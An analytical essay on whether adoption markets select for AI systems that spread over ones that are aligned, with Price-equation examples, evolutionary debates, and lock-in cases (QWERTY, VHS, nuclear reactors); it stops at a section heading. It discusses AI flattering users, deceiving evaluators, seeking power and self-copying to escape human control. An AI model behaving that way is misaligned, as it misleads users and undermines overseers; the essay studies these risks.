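# Whether adoption favours AI systems that spread well over AI systems that are better aligned

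## The argument that selection favours AI systems that spread

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for adoption much as other software does. A hospital buys one transcription model over another, a programmer builds an app on whichever model is cheapest to run, and a student tries a few chatbots and keeps the one that is pleasant to talk to. These choices are sensible, but none depends mainly on whether the system is honest or safe, and millions of choices like them decide which AI systems become common. Several writers have used evolutionary theory to ask whether, if adopters reward low cost, convenience and charm, systems that spread well will become dominant at the expense of those that behave well.

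Spreadability means the traits of a system that raise its rate of adoption, copying or retention, such as low price, easy installation, openness or agreeableness. Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its users and society would want on reflection, including being honest and avoiding harm. Selection occurs when some variants become more common because people adopt or copy them more than others. A system can be both spreadable and aligned. For example, a coding assistant that rarely deletes the wrong file is better aligned and also easier to sell. But agreeableness can help a model spread while making it less aligned, because people like a model that agrees with them, and it may do so when they are wrong.

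Companies, developers and users all select AI systems, but they rely on different information. AI companies decide which models to train further, release or retire. Their business customers decide which to buy, usually based on prices and test scores. Developers choose the model for everyone who uses their app. Users decide what to keep using, and they see the answers but often can't tell whether they are right. All of these groups know the price from the start but tend to learn about a system's alignment late, through its reputation or a scandal.

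### Lewontin's conditions

Evolution by natural selection does not need genes. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which it occurs in any population: individuals differ (variation), later individuals resemble the earlier ones they came from (heredity), and some variants leave more successors than others (differential propagation).

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argued that AI systems meet all three conditions. He expects variation because many organisations will want AI systems and will adapt them to their own purposes. He argues that AI systems can have heredity without offspring because it only requires new systems to resemble earlier ones. Engineers make a new version by modifying an old one, companies imitate a rival's successful product, and even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures,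 datasets and training environments that worked before. Differential propagation occurs because people copy and use some systems more than others.

He lists traits that help a system spread, including being useful, appearing useful and being hard to remove. A system can appear useful without being so when people cannot check its work. Developers train models partly on human approval, so they reward whatever people believe to be right, including falsehoods that match people's own mistakes. A system that daily operations depend on is harder to remove, so operators tend to keep it longer than one that nothing else depends on.

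Still, meeting Lewontin's conditions does not determine the direction of change. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of selection outside biology, and users abandoned Internet Explorer partly because of its reputation for poor security, despite the advantages Microsoft gave it. His evidence that competition has eroded safety is the move from inspectable, rule-based programs such as IBM's chess machine Deep Blue to deep learning, whose inner workings engineers struggle to interpret. This shows developers trading transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence about alignment because Deep Blue could only play chess and so had few ways to misbehave.

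Hendrycks drew the much broader conclusion that selection will tend to produce selfish AI. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI agent (a system that takes actions with software tools as well as producing text) told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes do better for its owner, and the owner's competitors will feel obliged to match it. He argues that over many generations this favours agents that deceive and seek power.

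This selfishness claim requires that competition be strong enough to overwhelm human attempts at control and that selfishness give a system an advantage. The more modest adoption claim requires only that adopters reward some trait other than alignment, and that systems with more of this trait tend to be less aligned. A chatbot that wins customers by flattery fits the adoption claim even if it has no drive to survive. The two claims need separate evidence, and most of the published dispute concerns selfishness.

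### When mean alignment falls

The adoption claim has an exact form. Give each system a share of total use, an alignment score *z*, and a growth factor *w*, which is its use in the next period divided by its use in this one. A system's new share is its old share times *w*, divided by the average *w*. Average the alignment scores using the new shares, subtract the old average, and what remains is

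change in mean alignment = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean(*w*)

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when better-aligned systems grow faster than the rest and negative when they grow more slowly. It is one of the two terms in the Price equation, which George Price worked out in the early 1970s for any trait in any population. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation.

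Suppose two systems have equal shares of a market. One scores 0.9 on alignment and its use grows by 10% a period. The other scores 0.5 and grows by 20%. Mean alignment starts at 0.70 and the mean growth factor is 1.15. The better-aligned system is 0.2 above the mean on alignment and 0.05 below it on growth, and the other is 0.2 below and 0.05 above, so the covariance between alignment and growth is −0.01. Dividing this by the mean growth factor gives a change of about −0.009, which lowers mean alignment to 0.69 after one period. These small changes compound, and after ten periods the better-aligned system has about 30% of the market.

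If adopters reward alignment instead, so that the safer system grows by 20% and its rival by 10%, the covariance becomes +0.01 and selection raises average alignment.

| Period | Safer system's share, rival growing faster | Mean alignment | Safer system's share, safer system growing faster | Mean alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.70 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.69 | 52% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 39% | 0.66 | 61% | 0.74 |
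| 10 | 30% | 0.62 | 70% | 0.78 |
| 20 | 15% | 0.56 | 85% | 0.84 |

Two features of the example matter for real markets. First, the safer system's use grows even when it loses to its rival. It multiplies by 2.6 over ten periods, so its maker could conclude from the sales figures that safety sells. Second, the safer system can lose without anyone disliking alignment. The rival may be cheaper because its maker spent less on testing. Alignment is then a correlated trait, meaning that it changes under selection because it is tied to another trait that buyers reward.

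Selection among these two systems also cannot push the mean below 0.5, the score of the worse one. The mean can fall further only if someone builds a worse system. The other term of the Price equation accounts for such changes by adding the average change in *z* from each system to its successor, weighted by the new shares. Biologists call it the mutation term, and for commercial AI it mostly represents retraining. If both makers improved their systems by 0.01 each period, the gain would slightly exceed the first period's loss. A market can therefore select against alignment while each system in it becomes better aligned, or the reverse.

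The rule is an identity that holds for AI systems, finches and brands of soap alike, so it is not evidence that alignment is falling. It only identifies what to measure, which is the sign of the covariance in a particular market. Researchers have begun to measure this, including with a simulated market of language models. Constant growth factors are also a simplification, because a product that becomes more appealing as more people use it can reach lock-in, where adopters keep choosing the leader even if a rival would have served them better.

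### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give the fullest answer to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this, because dog breeding meets them too.

Boudry and Friederich argue that the effects of selection depend on who does the selecting, which Lewontin's conditions don't specify. Blind selection, as in the wild, does tend to produce creatures that look after themselves. When people control reproduction, the outcome depends on what people want, and they have mostly wanted dogs that are meek and obedient. Aggressive dogs tend to leave no puppies because their owners have them put down. Boudry and Friederich take control of reproduction as the test of domestication, and by that test today's AI is clearly domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided to build and release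 GPT-5; it did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself. Developers can be expected to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, so such traits should be a handicap. On this reading, Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the minimal sense but draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

This seems to me a sound but limited objection to the selfishness claim. Hendrycks anticipated part of it in an appendix on artificial selection. He wrote that a developer who breeds out selfish traits may end up with a less competitive product, while other developers remain free to build the more competitive one. It may also be too late to select against a trait once people depend on the systems that have it. These points concern markets more than evolution in the wild, and they support the adoption claim more than the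 claim Hendrycks was defending.

Boudry and Friederich's best market example is aviation, where aircraft have become steadily safer under fierce competition. Airlines suffer badly when their safety fails. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security lapses at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say something similar of nuclear power. They argue that competition need not erode safety, provided that the pressures on sellers come from things like consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability law. In the terms of the covariance rule, passengers, regulators and courts made *w* rise with safety. The example shows that people can arrange this, but not that they have done so for AI. Boudry and Friederich themselves give two reasons for doubt. AI can fail in far more ways than an aircraft, and engineers understand its workings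 far less well.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took up the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a paper on what they call evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a breeder setting, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem setting, in which selection arises from an open environment that no one controls. With this distinction they concede a good deal to Boudry and Friederich. According to the technology site Stuff, they accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, though they think an escape is always possible. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary,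 they recommend that control over AI reproduction be centralised, absolute and complete.

Boudry replied in a commentary in the same journal that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime, since every existing system is still domesticated. In July, they argued in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) that even breeding controlled by humans can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, people can judge them only by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The three also argue that there is a trade-off between a system's usefulness and its controllability. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, which they regard as a possible way for AI to escape human-controlled breeding.

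In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants the point about phenotypes but notes that breeders worked that way for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genetics, and still produced the dogs they wanted. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides differ less in practice than their tone suggests. His deeper objection is that talk of AI deception misuses a biological term. A deceptive moth gains offspring by deceiving, but he says a deployed language model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

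That last statement is hard to accept for a commercial product. If a model's flattery keeps subscribers paying, its maker has a reason to reuse the training methods that produced it on the next model. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems facing survival pressures. But companies tend to reuse training procedures that yield popular products, and rivals tend to imitate them. Because this can happen without the model wanting anything, Boudry's argument counts against scheming machines but does not weaken the claim about adoption.

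*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter to the same journal, comes closer to the commercial case. Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess whether an AI deployment contains a working evolutionary loop. They list engagement and market performance among the selection pressures to check for, alongside benchmarks and evasion. They also propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories and model merges each version came from. A market of paying customers does not fit neatly into either the breeder or the ecosystem setting, because each company controls the reproduction of its own models but none controls the resulting mix.

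### Two models of when alignment pays

Two mathematical papers from 2026 examine when selection would favour aligned behaviour. Both concern a future in which AI systems reproduce more independently than they do now, and both use heavily simplified models. They are useful because each makes the role of human judgement explicit.

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. The amount they receive is the system's fitness. Fitness need not rise in this model, because a capable system may design poor successors. Harris shows that fitness does rise to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Because of these locked copies, the population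 never loses a good design.

He then supposes that fitness is the sum of two independently inherited parts, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving the human evaluators. The total can reach its maximum only if both parts do. Selection therefore drives the population towards both the most capable systems and the deception strategy that adds most to fitness. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Systems might still game the tests, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people.

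The result depends on deception bringing in more resources than honesty. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough and cut off their resources, honesty could bring in the most, and the same theorem would then predict honest systems. Harris also leaves out merging and borrowing between lineages, which are common in AI development.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology focus on what AI systems give up by being aligned. They consider families of AI copies that share the same weights. A copy can use everything it earns to replicate, or it can give up a fraction *c* to provide a service to people. In ordinary times, people can respond with a reward worth a fraction *B* of a copy's normal yield. After a shared breakdown, they can restore copies that would otherwise be lost. People sometimes misjudge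 which copies are helpful, so a helpful copy receives their support with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference, *r* = 2*s* − 1, measures how accurately people direct their support. It is 0 if they give support at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.

When *r* is 0, selection eliminates alignment completely, however much good it does. A thriving humanity may support more AI, but the unhelpful families share in that support without giving up any earnings. When *rB* is at least as large as *c*, selection favours full alignment because the extra reward makes up for the lost earnings. For example, if alignment reduces a copy's earnings by 10% and the reward is worth 15%, *r* must be at least two thirds, which means that people must direct their support correctly at least five times out of six.

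Between these cases, alignment can survive as insurance. A family that has been somewhat helpful grows a little more slowly in normal times but gets rescued after a disaster. If people offer rescue but no rewards, disasters strike in 2% of periods and alignment reduces growth by 10%, then at most a fifth of a family's behaviour will be aligned. None will be if people direct rescue correctly less than about 85% of the time. Once a family's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people could provide, no alignment survives, however accurately people judge.

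Lo and Zhao also ask who will judge AI systems, since telling helpful ones from unhelpful ones takes effort. If everybody benefits equally from the resulting alignment, people who skip the effort do better than those who make it. In their model, careful judges then die out and alignment is lost. Judging can persist if the judges keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people are already doing it. The model's careful and careless people are hereditary types who reproduce over human generations, which is a poor description of customers. But the free-rider problem is familiar from consumer markets, where few people would test a chatbot for honesty at their own expense so that strangers could buy a better one.

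The model is based throughout on the assumption that alignment makes an AI system less likely to be adopted. When customers are paying for good behaviour itself, as with the coding assistant that leaves the right files alone, alignment is not a disadvantage and the problem does not arise.

### A breeder who selects for sales

Domestication guarantees that somebody decides which AI systems get copied, but not that they select for safety. Boudry and Friederich write that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". Some breeders have wanted fighting dogs, and an army that selects AI for lethality would have domesticated AI that is very dangerous. Their examples involve breeders with violent aims, but the warning applies equally to breeders whose aim is revenue.

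They list profit incentives, consumer satisfaction, regulation and safety protocols among the criteria that make selfish AI unlikely. As long as such criteria are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection, they doubt that a system that seeks dominance would have any advantage. That is plausible, but a criterion unrelated to dominance can also be unrelated to honesty. In passing, they describe successful firms as those better at satisfying consumer demand "(or just manipulating consumers into buying)". The parenthesis matters more for the adoption claim than the rest of the sentence, because you can't tell from a sales figure whether consumers were satisfied or manipulated.

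Breeders also get traits they never chose. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder has a definite goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene, before anyone knew about genes. Buying software is closer to unconscious selection than to methodical selection. A customer who renews a subscription favours the product as a whole, which also helps preserve traits the customer didn't choose.

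When a product causes visible harm that people can trace to the seller, as with a poisonous potato or a plane crash, safety affects sales without much help. But someone whose chatbot agreed with a bad medical hunch may never connect the outcome with the chatbot, and may remember it as having listened to them. Where harms are this hard to trace, purchases give developers almost no information about alignment, and the sign of the covariance between alignment and adoption depends on what else buyers happen to like.

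## How an early lead becomes permanent: Arthur's model, QWERTY and VHS

In the two-system market described earlier, each system kept the same growth factor however many people used it. Many technologies instead show increasing returns to adoption, meaning that they become more attractive as more people adopt them. Buyers tend to learn about a system's alignment late, so the preferences of early buyers can settle such a market before buyers have that information.

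### Where increasing returns come from

Some increasing returns come from experience. Engineers find faults in a technology when many people use it, so later buyers get a better version. Others come from a network effect, in which a product's value to one user depends on how many others use it or build for it. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) gave the telephone as an example of a direct network effect, since a phone is worth more when there are more people to call. Personal computers have an indirect network effect, because a computer that sells well attracts more software, which benefits its owners even if they never exchange files. Similarly, foreign cars sold slowly at first because buyers knew that few garages could service them.

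AI chatbots have little direct network effect, because a user gains almost nothing when a stranger uses the same one. They can have an indirect network effect if developers build tools for the most popular model.

A technology's installed base is its existing users and the products built to work with it. Existing users and developers also face a switching cost, which is the money, time, data or habits they lose by moving to a rival. Switching costs and network effects both help the incumbent, but they affect different people. A company that has tuned thousands of prompts to one model faces a switching cost even if nobody else uses that model. Someone choosing a first model faces no switching cost, but may still pick the market leader for the tools built to work with it. Farrell and Klemperer's survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, notes that switching costs can even encourage small firms to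 enter a market, although they discourage sellers from trying to win one another's existing customers.

Adopters can become locked in to a leader when a rival would have served them better, even if each of them chooses sensibly given what everybody else has already chosen.

### Arthur's model

W. Brian Arthur published the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), a working paper on the same model, opens with an island where cars have just arrived and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers start out on both sides, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. Something as minor as a dog running into the road may determine which side gets that lead.

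In Arthur's model, people replace an outdated machine with one of two new technologies, A or B, and keep what they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose one at a time in random order. Each person's payoff is a base amount, which is higher for the technology they naturally prefer, plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Each person chooses whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment.

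Let *d* be A's lead, meaning the number of people who have adopted A minus the number who have adopted B. Suppose that adopters prefer their own technology by *g* units and that the bonus is *r* units per earlier adopter. (Arthur lets both numbers differ between the two types.) A B-leaning adopter who chooses A gives up *g* and gains *r* for every adopter in A's lead, so A becomes the better choice when

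*r* × *d* > *g*, or equivalently *d* > *g*/*r*

By the same reasoning, A-leaning adopters choose B once B's lead exceeds *g*/*r*. As long as the lead stays between these two thresholds, people follow their own leanings, and each choice raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability. Beyond either threshold, both types choose the leader, so every new choice lengthens the lead and it becomes permanent.

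For example, suppose each type prefers its own technology by 2 units and the bonus is 0.1 per earlier adopter. The threshold is then 2/0.1 = 20. When A leads by 20, a B-leaning adopter is indifferent. If adopters break ties by following their own preference, the market locks in when the lead reaches 21. A stronger network effect makes this happen sooner. With a bonus of 0.2, the threshold is 10.

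A head start improves the leader's odds. When a lead moves by fair coin tosses between two barriers, its chance of reaching one barrier first is its distance from the other barrier divided by the distance between them. If A starts 10 adopters ahead, its lead is 31 steps from the barrier at −21, and the barriers are 42 steps apart, so A wins with probability 31/42, or about 74%, compared with 50% if it had no head start.

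The lock-in thresholds depend on the difference in the number of adopters, so market share can be a poor guide to how close a market is to reaching them. Starting from zero, this market locks in after 441 adopters on average. The winner would then have 231 adopters and the loser 210, so the race would still look close, with the leader on 52%, even though the market had already locked in.

Arthur contrasts this with diminishing returns, where popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power uses up the good dam sites. The thresholds then push the market back towards balance, and the order in which people arrive doesn't matter. Under increasing returns, two markets with the same products and kinds of customer can end up with different winners.

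### The price of turning back

To reverse A's lead, a sponsor of B has to pay adopters to choose B. When A is 100 adopters ahead, the network bonus favours A by 10 units, which leaves a B-leaning adopter 8 units better off with A and an A-leaning adopter 12 units better off. The payment must at least match that difference to move the next adopter to B. One payment changes little, because the following adopter faces almost the same lead, so the sponsor must keep paying until B is 21 ahead.

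| A's lead | Chance that A wins if nobody intervenes | Payment to move a B-leaning adopter | Payment to move an A-leaning adopter | Expected total payments until B locks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 10 | 74% | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| 20 | 98% | 0 | 4 | 41 |
| 50 | 100% | 3 | 7 | 148 |
| 100 | 100% | 8 | 12 | 525 |
| 200 | 100% | 18 | 22 | 2,030 |

The payment per adopter grows in proportion to the lead, but the total grows roughly with the square of the lead, because a longer lead means both larger payments and more of them. Arthur similarly concluded that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance has little room for error, since a subsidy to the loser can easily be either too small to have any effect or so large that it drives out the winner.

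Now suppose that every adoption of A harms bystanders by 5 units. Adopters compare only their own payoffs, so the harm does not enter the inequality above, and the threshold would stay at 20 even if the harm were 500 units. Benefits to bystanders do not change the threshold either, so a safe leader with a long lead would keep out a dangerous newcomer just as reliably.

The harm does affect whether a switch to B would be worthwhile. If everyone who arrived from now on took B instead of A, each would lose, on average, 0.1 units for every adopter in A's current lead, while each choice of B would spare bystanders 5 units of harm. The switch is therefore worthwhile while the lead is below 50. But adopters all choose A once the lead passes 20, so between 20 and 50 their choices leave society worse off. Above 50, the benefit of A's larger network outweighs the harm, so the switch is no longer worthwhile.

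Timing matters just as much if a court makes adopters pay the 5 units themselves. Both types would immediately choose B if A led by 10, but would still choose A and pay the damages if it led by 100.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Nobody in the model owns a technology, sets its price or thinks about what later adopters will do. The bonus also keeps growing with each adoption, and Arthur notes that if it levels off, both technologies may survive. Foresight would not necessarily prevent lock-in, because people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now. Arthur concluded that such expectations can make lock-in worse.

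### Compatibility and waiting

Compatibility can remove the advantage of a lead without anyone paying adopters to switch. If A and B can each run software written for the other, buyers of either get the benefit of both networks, so it no longer matters which has more users. But Katz and Shapiro modelled firms that choose how much to sell and whether to make their products compatible with their rivals', and found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare. Weak firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

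Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied the problem from the adopters' side in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). In their model, two firms use an old standard and each must decide whether to move to a new one, without knowing how keen the other is. Both may prefer the new standard yet stay with the old one, because each is willing to follow but not to go first. This "excess inertia", as Farrell and Saloner called it, disappears in the model if both firms know that they both want the change. A safer AI model could fail in this way even if every customer wanted it, so a survey that found users wanted one would not be evidence that they were about to adopt it.

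### QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is QWERTY, the standard typewriter keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters on his machine tended to jam when keys were struck in quick succession. He spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce jamming, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. They put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

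QWERTY's early lead was small. By David's account, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, and some used a layout called "Ideal", whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. These machines didn't need QWERTY to reduce jamming, yet between 1895 and 1905 their main makers began offering it too.

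David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Each QWERTY machine sold therefore made QWERTY training more valuable, and each typist trained on QWERTY made the machines more valuable to employers. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but trained typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

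The word "wrong" has been much harder to defend than the rest of the story. David relied on a 1940s US Navy experiment with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak patented in 1932. The experiment supposedly showed that the gain in efficiency would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an advocate's page, the Navy chose fourteen typists for the 1944 study, and they needed an average of 52 hours of training to regain their old speed. To recover 52 hours within ten eight-hour days, they would have had to become about 65% faster, while even the Apple advertisement that David quotes promised only 20–40%.

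Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the typing studies in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, so the independence of the Navy's wartime experiment on his layout is doubtful. In Earle Strong's 1956 trial for the US General Services Administration, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved less with further training than a comparison group that stayed on QWERTY.

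"Virtually no evidence" is slightly too strong. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, defends David's and Arthur's accounts and points out that studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found Dvorak 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, had eight experienced typists type common letter pairs on both keyboards and found a 4% advantage for Dvorak. But with gains this small, retraining would not be worthwhile for most people. If retraining takes 52 hours and raises speed by 5%, a typist recovers the lost time after 1,040 hours of typing. That is half a year for a full-time typist and about four years for someone who types an hour each working day.

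QWERTY therefore supports Arthur's mechanism better than it supports David's conclusion. A small early lead outlasted the reason for the design, and typists got stuck with the layout they had learned, but the loss seems to have been at most a few per cent of typing speed. Anyone can now change the layout in their computer's settings, so people stay on QWERTY mostly because relearning takes effort.

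### VHS and Betamax

The other standard example is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, and the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) launched VHS the following year. Tapes made for one did not fit the other. In the usual account, Betamax was the better machine, but VHS gained an early advantage by luck, and increasing returns then enabled it to win the market. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote his working paper, still describes Betamax as technologically better. Arthur was more careful. In a 1990 article he said that the two formats started with roughly equal shares and that, if the claim about Betamax was true, the market had not chosen the best outcome.

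Sales figures contradict the first part of this. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, found that Betamax led early, with 58% of the market in 1975–77, but fell behind VHS in 1978 and never recovered. Sony could easily have misread its position, because Betamax sales kept rising every year until the mid-1980s even as its market share fell. By 1984 VHS was outselling Betamax four to one.

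The claim that Betamax was better is also weak. According to Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the main technical difference between the formats was the size of the cassette. Sony wanted its Betamax cassette to be no bigger than a paperback, and at first it held one hour of recording. JVC's larger VHS cassette held two hours, enough for most films. When Sony reached two hours, JVC's parent company Matsushita went to four, because the American distributor RCA wanted a machine that could record a football game. RCA began selling that machine in 1977, and within months VHS was ahead in the United States. Of four reviews of picture quality in *Consumer Reports*, two favoured VHS, one favoured Betamax and one was a tie.

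Cusumano and colleagues put less weight on the product and more on JVC's alliances. They found that neither format kept an advantage in features, price or picture quality for long. Sony would not build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, and it refused Hitachi's request for a licence in 1975. JVC supplied Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi and then signed up most of the European brands. By 1978 the VHS group had about two thirds of Japan's capacity to make video recorders. The two explanations are compatible, since playing time influenced which companies joined the alliance. RCA had tested 200 of its own recorders with American customers and concluded that two hours was the minimum playing time they would accept, so it declined Sony's one-hour machine.

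Arthur's thresholds help to explain why Sony's lead was not enough. In the 1970s, people mostly used video recorders to tape television programmes, so an owner gained little from other people having the same format. When each adopter adds only a small bonus, the threshold is high. The early buyers were also few compared with those still to come. Japanese production passed a million machines in 1978 and doubled every year until 1981. VHS was already in front when film rental became popular in the 1980s and shops concentrated on the majority format, which raised the bonus and lowered the threshold. Cusumano and colleagues think that without film rental, Betamax might have survived as a second format.

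VHS shows that a market can abandon an early leader for something buyers want more, in this case longer recordings. A shop could advertise the recording time on the box, and a customer could check it on the first evening. Buyers can't check in the same way whether a product will harm someone else, or whether an AI model will give good advice in a crisis.

### Three degrees of path dependence

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on earlier events as well as present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three claims that people call path dependence, and illustrate each with video recorders.

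First-degree path dependence does no damage. If VHS and Betamax were equally good, past events determined which one won, but nobody was worse off. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to be a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, as would be the case if Betamax had later developed into a much better format than anyone expected. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. Somebody knew, or could have known, that another choice was better, and there was a feasible way to get there, but the market still didn't take it. The error is also third-degree if people now know that switching is worth more than it costs and still don't switch, even if the original choice was reasonable.

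Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but had found no convincing case of the third. They reason that an avoidable loss is also an opportunity for profit. Arthur's model leaves out owners, who can sell at a loss in the early years and recover the money later. The owner of the technology that will eventually be worth more can afford to lose more, and so should win. Sellers do seem to think this way. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, says the company launched its Java programming language on the basis of Arthur's ideas.

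Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. In experimental markets run by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, people never stayed with an inferior product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they concluded that the danger of this happening exists more in the minds of theorists than in real markets.

This argument is good when the losses fall on buyers but much weaker when they fall on others. Suppose one technology is worth 10 units to each buyer but does 5 units of harm to bystanders, while a safer one is worth 8 and harms nobody. The safer one is better for society, with a net value of 8 rather than 5. But a seller can only collect what buyers will pay, so the owner of the harmful technology can afford a larger early discount. Competition between owners, which is supposed to prevent lock-in, would then help lock in the harmful technology. The bystanders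 could in principle pay for a change, but they may be numerous and unaware of each other, or not yet born.

Liebowitz and Margolis define third-degree path dependence by total social benefit, so harm to bystanders counts. Lock-in to an unsafe system would therefore be second-degree if the danger was discovered only after the market had settled, and third-degree if somebody knew of it while a better choice was still feasible. A second-degree case becomes third-degree once people learn of the danger, if switching would still bring a net benefit. In the worked example, switching brings a net benefit only while the lead is below 50.

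Establishing a third-degree case would require records from the time, such as test results or internal warnings, showing that someone knew about the difference in safety. There must also have been a safer alternative that worked. Liebowitz and Margolis are rightly wary of claims that an abandoned technology would have been better if it had received the same investment, which they think nobody can prove or disprove. They mention electric cars, and the same difficulty affects arguments about the light-water nuclear reactor. Finally, the benefits of changing course must exceed the full cost, including the cost of running the policy that brings the change about.

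The hardest part is showing that the installed base keeps people with the leader, since buyers may simply prefer its product. One test is to see what newcomers choose when compatibility or a subsidy cancels the leader's advantage. Another is to compare markets that developed separately. VHS won in Japan, Europe and the United States, so an accident in any one of them is unlikely to explain its success. For AI models, the rate at which customers already switch suppliers is an early indication of how strongly the installed base keeps them with the leader.

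If buyers would choose the harmful product even in a new market, the problem is an ordinary externality, like pollution, and charging them for the harm can work at any time. If they choose it because so many others already use it, the charge must also outweigh that advantage, so it has to be larger the later it is introduced.

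## The light-water nuclear reactor

QWERTY slows typists a little at most, but a badly chosen nuclear reactor can harm people who had no part in choosing it. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990), the economist Robin Cowan applied Arthur's model to the light-water reactor, which dominates nuclear power worldwide. He argued that it was inferior to other designs and won largely because the US Navy had developed it early for submarines. Light water was already entrenched by the time rival designs were ready for the civilian market.

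### The competing designs

A reactor gets its heat from a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator, which slows the neutrons enough to sustain the reaction, and a coolant, which carries the heat away to make steam. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water serves as both. A pressurised-water reactor keeps this water liquid and uses it to boil a separate supply, while a boiling-water reactor makes steam directly in the core.

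Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so these reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a higher proportion of easily split atoms. Heavy water, made with a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer neutrons and allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. But heavy water is expensive and hard to make, as Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains. Canada accepted this cost in its CANDU reactors. Britain and France moderated their early power reactors with graphite and cooled them with carbon dioxide gas.

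| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel | If the coolant escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | The chain reaction stops, but leftover heat can melt the fuel |
| Heavy water (CANDU) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | The reaction speeds up until shutdown systems stop it, and leftover heat can melt the fuel |
| Gas-cooled graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural or slightly enriched uranium | Control rods must stop the reaction, but the large core heats up slowly |

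### From submarines to power stations

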